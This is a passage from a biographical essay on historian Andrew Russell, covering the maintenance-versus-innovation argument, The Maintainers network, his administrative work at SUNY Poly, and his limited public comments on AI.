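Russell and Vinsel have other evidence that the total was too low. In *Point/Counterpoint*, an exchange published by the IEEE, they cite the D+ that the American Society of Civil Engineers gave the country's infrastructure, and put the damage from potholes at $3 billion a year. Civil engineers have an interest in giving a low grade, because they would get much of the work if governments spent more, but the pothole damage is harder to dismiss.

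### The status and pay of maintainers

The people who do this work usually have low status. Vinsel and Russell's most extreme example is India, where higher castes shunned the people who cleaned sewers. In Western countries, customers and managers humiliate janitors and call-center workers. Engineering's highest prizes go to people who create something new, although about 70 percent of engineers maintain or oversee existing systems. Vinsel and Russell argue that innovation-speak makes this worse by teaching young people to see themselves as innovators, when most will take jobs that are essential but not innovative.

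Their figures on pay are less clear. Pang cites the book's estimates that two-thirds of American workers maintain infrastructure, places or people, and that 65 percent of maintainers make less than $20 an hour. Eurasia Review puts the share of maintainers at 95 percent, which seems to count nearly everyone who isn't an innovator. Pay in a category that covers most of the workforce can't be very different from pay in general. The category also includes well-paid software engineers, since maintenance takes 60 to 80 percent of software budgets. The claim about low pay is more convincing for cleaners and care workers than for maintainers as a whole.

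Vinsel and Russell propose paying maintenance workers more and budgeting for the whole life of a road or building before work begins. They offer organizations three principles: maintenance sustains success, it depends on culture and management, and it requires constant care.

In *Make Maintainers*, Russell and Vinsel suggest that engineering students learn reliability-centered maintenance, a formal method for managing a system's upkeep, and design products that are easy to repair. For their final-year projects, students could update old software or improve a transit agency's maintenance routines, instead of building robots and drones as they tend to now. Russell and Vinsel base these proposals on the ethics of care, a branch of feminist theory that starts from people's dependence on each other. Engineering courses usually leave this theory out, but when the engineer Angela Bielefeldt asked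 64 engineering students which of five ethical theories was closest to their own view, 18 chose the ethics of care, more than chose any other.

### Does innovation-speak cause neglect?

Russell and Vinsel have made the causal claim with varying confidence. In a July 2017 *New York Times* essay, quoted in B2Beat's *Fix Things First; Then Innovate* (2017), they traced government inaction on infrastructure to Americans' "impoverished and immature conception of technology". In *Education Week* (2019), they wrote only that the constant pursuit of innovation "can lead us to neglect" maintenance. When *The Agility Effect*, a company magazine, asked Russell whether the past decade's digital acceleration had led organizations to neglect maintenance, he said it was "probably culturally specific".

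General Electric (GE) is the book's main business case. The company lost five-sixths of its market value over about a dozen years, while a new chief executive tried to copy the big technology firms. But Eurasia Review, which is friendly to the book, notes that the trouble went back to the previous chief executive, Jack Welch, who had moved much of the company into financial services. GE relied so heavily on finance before the 2008 crash that it could have lost much of its value even without the push for innovation. Comparing GE with similar companies that had only one of the two, a heavy reliance on finance or a taste for innovation-speak, would help separate the causes.

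The infrastructure case has a different problem. The split in federal funding and the politics of ribbon-cutting would encourage neglect even if nobody used the word "innovation". The timing also counts against the strong version of the claim. Use of the word took off after the Second World War and grew faster from the 1990s, but contempt for people who clean sewers is much older. The economist Albert Hirschman was already urging countries to acquire a "maintenance habit" in 1958, as Russell and Vinsel themselves point out.

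Their argument is stronger for universities, where administrators openly reorganized courses and rewards in the name of innovation. But Russell and Vinsel acknowledge that engineering schools favored invention and design long before that. Innovation-speak probably makes neglect worse in organizations whose leaders act on it. The evidence that it is a main cause of bad roads is weak, and the two may just occur together in a country that has long preferred building things to repairing them.

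### Critics and reviewers

One could object that innovation and maintenance complement each other. In the IEEE exchange, Ella Atkins, an aerospace engineer at the University of Michigan, argued for innovation. She wrote that a decades-old invention "may be better to replace than repair", and that a caretaker fixes potholes while an innovator looks for transportation that kills no one.

In their half of the exchange, Russell and Vinsel argue that every innovation becomes something to maintain, as Grand Central Station and the Hoover Dam did, and that innovation already has enough advocates. Elsewhere they say that innovation is important, that engineering courses should teach both innovation and maintenance, and that they want innovation "put to work" in maintaining things. These statements show that Russell and Vinsel aren't against new technology, but they don't help much with Atkins's practical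 point. Whether to replace or repair an old bridge depends on the costs for that bridge, so a general call for balance can't settle it.

*Innovative Maintenance, Maintaining Innovation*, a libertarian reply to the *Aeon* essay published in 2017, grants that people overpraise innovation but finds no reason to think central planners would pay for maintenance better than markets do. The federal figures somewhat support this criticism, since they show the government favoring new building. But most roads have no owner who loses customers when the surface breaks up, so a market would not automatically repair them either. Russell and Vinsel see support for maintenance in both the conservative duty to care for what earlier generations left and the progressive case for public works.

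Reviews of *The Innovation Delusion* were mostly favorable. Pang, a Silicon Valley futurist, wrote that he should have hated the book but agreed with its main points. He also thought innovation and maintenance were often hard to tell apart, since companies that move to a four-day week have to reinvent how they work so that their staff can last. Kirkus Reviews called the argument "vibrant" and "sure-footed". Even *Critical Review of The Innovation Delusion* (2025) recommends the book to young people and policymakers. Pang and Eurasia Review both accept that pursuing innovation draws money and attention away from upkeep, but neither discusses how one would show it.

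### The Maintainers network

Russell and Vinsel held a second conference in 2017. That year Jessica Meyerson began helping them with organization, and she later became the third co-director. She worked at the Educopia Institute, a nonprofit that supports networks of libraries and similar groups. The third conference, in 2019, lasted two and a half days, had four parallel tracks and brought in more people who did maintenance for a living. One theme of Russell's closing summary was the status of maintenance labor, according to the Software Sustainability Institute's *Maintenance in 2019*.

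In December 2018 the network announced support from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds research in science and technology. The money went mainly to studying maintenance in particular professions and sharing good practice, with staff support from Educopia. In 2020 Sloan gave SUNY Poly another grant, of $599,641 over three years, with Russell as the investigator. The Sloan Foundation's *To support and extend a movement that advocates for the importance of* (2020) lists a plan for "long-term sustainability" among the things the grant would pay for. The network's other main funder between 2020 and 2025 was Siegel Family Endowment, founded by the financier David Siegel.

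The network used this money to hire staff and move online, a change the pandemic sped up. It also paid more than a dozen fellows, including community organizers, artists and repairers, to run events and publish their work. Educopia's *The Shapes of The Maintainers* reports that the early conferences had been too abstract for many practitioners, and that during the pandemic the people the network most wanted to reach were often too busy to take part. It also reports that several proposals for larger funding failed.

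Siegel Family Endowment (2026) reports that thousands of people attended the network's events, but that the organizers could not trace what they did afterward. The network has left direct policy work to its partners, and it typically doesn't reach home health aides, parks workers or mechanics, which is a weakness in a movement that says so much about the dignity of such workers. Siegel helped pay for the network, so its favorable judgments deserve some caution, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these limits.

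By fall 2024 long-term funding was still uncertain, and the steering committee decided to continue on a smaller scale, as Coelho (2025) explained in *Concluding the Grant Funded Period*. The co-directors, Liliana Coelho and Lauren Dapena Fraiz, stepped back in July 2025. They had considered closing the network, but former fellows asked them not to. The staff put the network's published work in a free online archive and wrote a study guide. The Raft Foundation replaced Educopia as fiscal sponsor, the organization that legally holds a project's money.

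In *Where We're Going… A New Network-led Chapter!*, Dapena Fraiz (2025) named a five-member interim committee to run the network for 2025–26: Himani Kulkarni, Sam Bennett, Mathew Lubari, Nathan Proctor and Purna Sarkar. Neither founder is on it, but Russell has kept in touch, and Sarkar invited him to discuss *The Innovation Delusion* in an online event planned for January 2026.

The network now runs largely on volunteers. Its monthly online sessions, in which people set aside time together for upkeep they have neglected, stopped at the end of 2025. In *Re-launching Monthly Maintenance Sessions*, Posch (2026) announced that she and two other members would restart them in February. The mailing list was still in use that August, when a researcher in France asked for existing work on the right to repair textiles, which the European Union's 2024 directive left out.

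## What has he done at SUNY Poly, and what has he said about artificial intelligence?

Russell became dean of arts and sciences at SUNY Poly in June 2016, two months after the first Maintainers conference, and for the next six years he helped lead the network while running the college. The job brought him back to the Utica area, where he had grown up in the village of Clinton. He supervised about 40 faculty and about 50 part-time teachers, and managed a budget of $4.1 million a year. He was responsible for 11 undergraduate and graduate programs and for the general education courses taken by students in every college.

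Russell reports in his CV that enrollment in arts and sciences grew by 45 percent between fall 2016 and fall 2021. He doesn't give the number of students or compare his college with the rest of SUNY Poly, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth was his doing. He also lists a new writing and communications center, and says he led efforts to fund, design, and build or renovate more than a dozen labs for subjects from chemistry to game design. When SUNY Poly (2022) announced his next post, it mentioned his work on new programs in data science and communications, but not the enrollment growth or the labs.

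### Officer-in-charge

On December 13, 2022, SUNY's trustees voted to begin moving SUNY Poly's College of Nanoscale Science and Engineering to the University at Albany. Two days later, Russell took over all of SUNY Poly as officer-in-charge. He replaced Tod Laursen, who had been acting president for two years.

The nanoscale college was in Albany, about 90 miles from Utica. Its researchers worked on materials and devices measured in billionths of a meter, including computer chips. The college had previously belonged to the University at Albany, and the Greater Utica Chamber, a business group, called the trustees' decision to return it the "reunification resolution". Neither the Chamber's account nor Russell's first message to the campus gives the trustees' reasons. Geography may have been a factor, since the college and the university were both in Albany. Russell knew how difficult it was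 to run one university in two places because he had worked on integrating the Utica and Albany sites as dean, and he now had to help separate them.

SUNY Poly lost its degrees in nanoscience and nanoengineering. It kept the programs in Utica, which included engineering, cybersecurity, computer science, business, nursing and the humanities, and now groups them into four colleges. On the day of the trustees' vote, its press office still described a university with "billions of dollars in high-tech investments" and hundreds of corporate partners. Most of those investments and partners were presumably in Albany, so the Utica campus needed to redefine its purpose.

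In *A Message from Officer in Charge Dr. Andrew Russell*, Russell (2022) told the campus that the chancellor had assigned him to plan the future of the Utica campus and to see that the transfer left the nanoscale researchers well placed to continue their work. He acknowledged "some confusing news reports" and promised to keep people informed. He introduced himself as a historian whose subjects included the Internet, women in computing and "the importance of stability in complex systems". He didn't use the word "maintenance" or mention *The Innovation Delusion*, although much of his new job was to keep classes, payroll and student services going while a large part of the university left. According to his CV, the trustees had also told him to make sure that students and staff did not lose out during the transition.

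The transfer was complete by August 2023. SUNY Poly says this was four months ahead of schedule, and Russell says in his CV that the trustees' deadline was December 2023. The Chamber says December 2023 was only the deadline for a "comprehensive transition plan". If the Chamber is right, Russell and his counterparts in Albany finished the transfer before the plan was even due, and were further ahead of schedule than SUNY Poly says. But the claim of an early finish comes from Russell and his employer, and the University at Albany's staff did much of the work too.

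The plan for Utica took longer. Russell's CV records a draft "strategic framework" by March 2023, three months after he took over. When the new president praised him more than a year later, it was still for helping to lay the "foundations" of strategic planning. The delay doesn't necessarily mean he failed, since a new president usually wants to write his own plan, and an officer-in-charge who expects to leave can't commit his successor to much.

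### Chip makers and the $44 million

Russell also says that in 2023 he led SUNY Poly's successful request for $44 million in capital funding. Governor Kathy Hochul and SUNY's chancellor, John B. King Jr., announced the money that November, the month after Russell stopped running the campus. The timing fits his account, and whoever ran the campus would normally have made such a request, but his CV is the only source for his leading part in it. SUNY's later announcements (2024, 2026) credit the governor and don't mention him.

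The money is for a larger health science wing, updated nursing labs, a robotics and advanced manufacturing lab, and a center where students learn to make and package semiconductors. Packaging means enclosing a finished chip and connecting it so that it can go into a product. In 2024, SUNY put the center's cost at $20 million, part of which comes from the $44 million. The plans included about 5,000 square feet of cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust from ruining the chips, and training for up to 150 people a year.

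SUNY expected the first training programs to begin in the first half of 2025 and all the equipment to be in place by early 2026. In February 2026 it still described the semiconductor lab and the other projects in the future tense. Press offices often reuse old paragraphs, so this is weak evidence of a delay, though it doesn't suggest that the center was finished.

The chip industry matters to SUNY Poly because it is hiring nearby. Russell told local businesses that the campus prepared students for high-tech jobs, and that this was especially important with the growth of chip plants "led by Wolfspeed and, soon, Micron". Both companies are partners of the university, as are Danfoss, Menlo Micro and Indium, a materials company with its own recruiters in the region. When the president, Winston Soboyejo, later announced Russell's promotion, he called him "instrumental" in many conversations with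 the industry, but didn't say what came of them.

Russell and Vinsel advise budgeting for upkeep in advance, and a cleanroom is a good test of that advice because it needs money for filters, power and technicians every year. Besides paying for new labs, New York gave SUNY Poly $6.3 million in support for the academic years 2023/24 and 2024/25, which SUNY describes as an increase of nearly 57 percent in operating aid. SUNY's announcements don't include the labs' running costs, so it is impossible to tell whether the extra aid is enough.

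### Deputy to the president, then provost

In his first message as officer-in-charge, Russell said he meant to go back to being dean. When SUNY (2023) announced Soboyejo's appointment that September, King congratulated Russell on his return to the college. Soboyejo, a materials scientist who had been provost and then interim president of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, started on October 2 and gave Russell a different job.

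The job was deputy to the president for strategy and planning. Russell helped Soboyejo take over, worked on the strategic plan and a separate enrollment plan, and oversaw programs paid for by a SUNY fund for campus change. SUNY Poly dates the post from October to December 2023, while Russell's CV lists it as continuing to the "present" alongside his work as provost. SUNY Poly's dates probably describe his main job better. The official who runs the president's office now leads strategic planning, according to SUNY Poly's *President's Cabinet* page.

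He became interim provost in January 2024, and in May, after a national search, SUNY Poly gave him the permanent post. He still held it in August 2026, when he described himself on his website as provost and vice president for academic affairs. According to the cabinet page, he oversees the deans, the library, the registrar and the academic budget. He is also responsible for admissions and for the campus's re-accreditation, a periodic review by an outside commission that American universities must pass to keep their students eligible for federal aid. Babak Elahi is now dean of arts and sciences.

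He has had less time for history. In 2022 he published a book and a long article with Pelkey and Robbins and gave keynote lectures in Denmark and Luxembourg. His CV lists three works from the years since he took charge of the campus: a chapter called "Endless Frontiers of Maintenance", a book review and a conference paper on garages as places of inquiry. He still teaches a little, including a first-year seminar in the fall of 2024 and again in 2025.

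### Artificial intelligence

As provost, Russell oversees the teaching side of SUNY Poly's AI program, which the university has promoted under two names. Its nearly identical pages, *AI for All* and *AI in Action*, describe a campus-wide program of courses, research and training for employers, with AI taught in all four colleges, from first-year seminars to advanced degrees. In April 2025 SUNY Poly was one of eight SUNY campuses to share $5 million for developing AI programs, according to Flack Broadcasting's *SUNY Poly among eight total New York campuses receiving funding for developing* (2025). A year later the campus held a three-day "AI in Action Showcase", with sessions on manufacturing, health care, education and work (SUNY Poly, 2026).

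Both program pages refer questions to the provost's office but quote only Soboyejo. He promises that the program will keep SUNY Poly "at the forefront of innovation, ethics, and real-world impact", and only the program's name differs between the two versions of the quotation. Russell and Vinsel would easily have recognized this as innovation-speak. But nothing on either page shows that Russell wrote or approved it, and objecting to every such sentence in his university's publicity would take up most of a provost's time.

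Russell has spoken publicly about students' use of AI at least once, in a Spectrum News interview with his colleague Steven Schneider. SUNY Poly's *Dr. Steven M. Schneider Named SUNY AI for the Public Good Fellow* summarizes their remarks without separating Russell's from Schneider's. They described students learning to use AI as a tool for building "their own models of knowledge", and stressed that it should improve human judgment and learning, not replace them. This is a common position among university administrators.

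On May 8, 2024, the week before SUNY Poly made him permanent provost, Russell sat on a panel at a conference on the political economy of AI at Harvard's Ash Center. The panel discussed how societies have organized technological innovation differently in the past. The Ash Center's *Conference on the Political Economy of AI* reports that the panel's central point was that today's model, in which investors put up very large sums, is "neither necessary nor eternal". It credits Russell with raising the industry's concentration and pointing out that technology companies' dependence on massive starting capital, often from venture capital funds, is new.

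Judging from his own books, the new thing about it could be the amount of money a company needs before it can compete at all. Concentration is familiar from AT&T and IBM, which he has spent much of his career studying, and venture capital grew up alongside the networking start-ups in *Circuits, Packets, and Protocols*. The 1968 ruling on telephone equipment was enough to let small firms compete with AT&T and IBM. If starting a rival now takes an enormous investment, a similar ruling would help far fewer firms, and governments that want competition might have to supply money or computers as well. The suggestion about government support goes beyond anything the Ash Center attributes to him.

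SUNY Poly's *Dr. Andrew Russell Participates on Harvard Panel* (2024) reports that the panelists compared government promotion of AI with the growth of Silicon Valley, the development of the Internet, and public investment in semiconductors and drugs. They also discussed the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the need to develop AI in the public interest. The university attributes all of this to "Dr. Russell and peers", without separating his views from theirs. The fullest record is the center's podcast recording of the panel, AshCast's *Panel 3*. The episode notes list the historians Marc Aidinoff and Mar Hicks as the other speakers and Susannah Glickman as moderator.

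Several people from the conference went on to write essays about AI, which Pascal introduced later that year in *Political Economy of AI Essay Collection*. In their essay, Hicks and David Gray Widder argued that companies, investors and the media had worked to persuade the public that generative AI was inevitable. Their argument has much in common with the critique of innovation-speak, but Russell wrote none of the essays in the collection.

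His CV lists no publication on AI. The closest items are a 2014 article on teaching ethics to data scientists, written with Vinsel and six others, and his review of *Labor's End*, a history of how the promise of automation made work worse. He has made no known public statement on AI risk, including whether advanced systems might escape human control. His doubts about innovation-speak could lead him either to dismiss the industry's warnings about AI as more salesmanship or to treat them as a reason to slow down.
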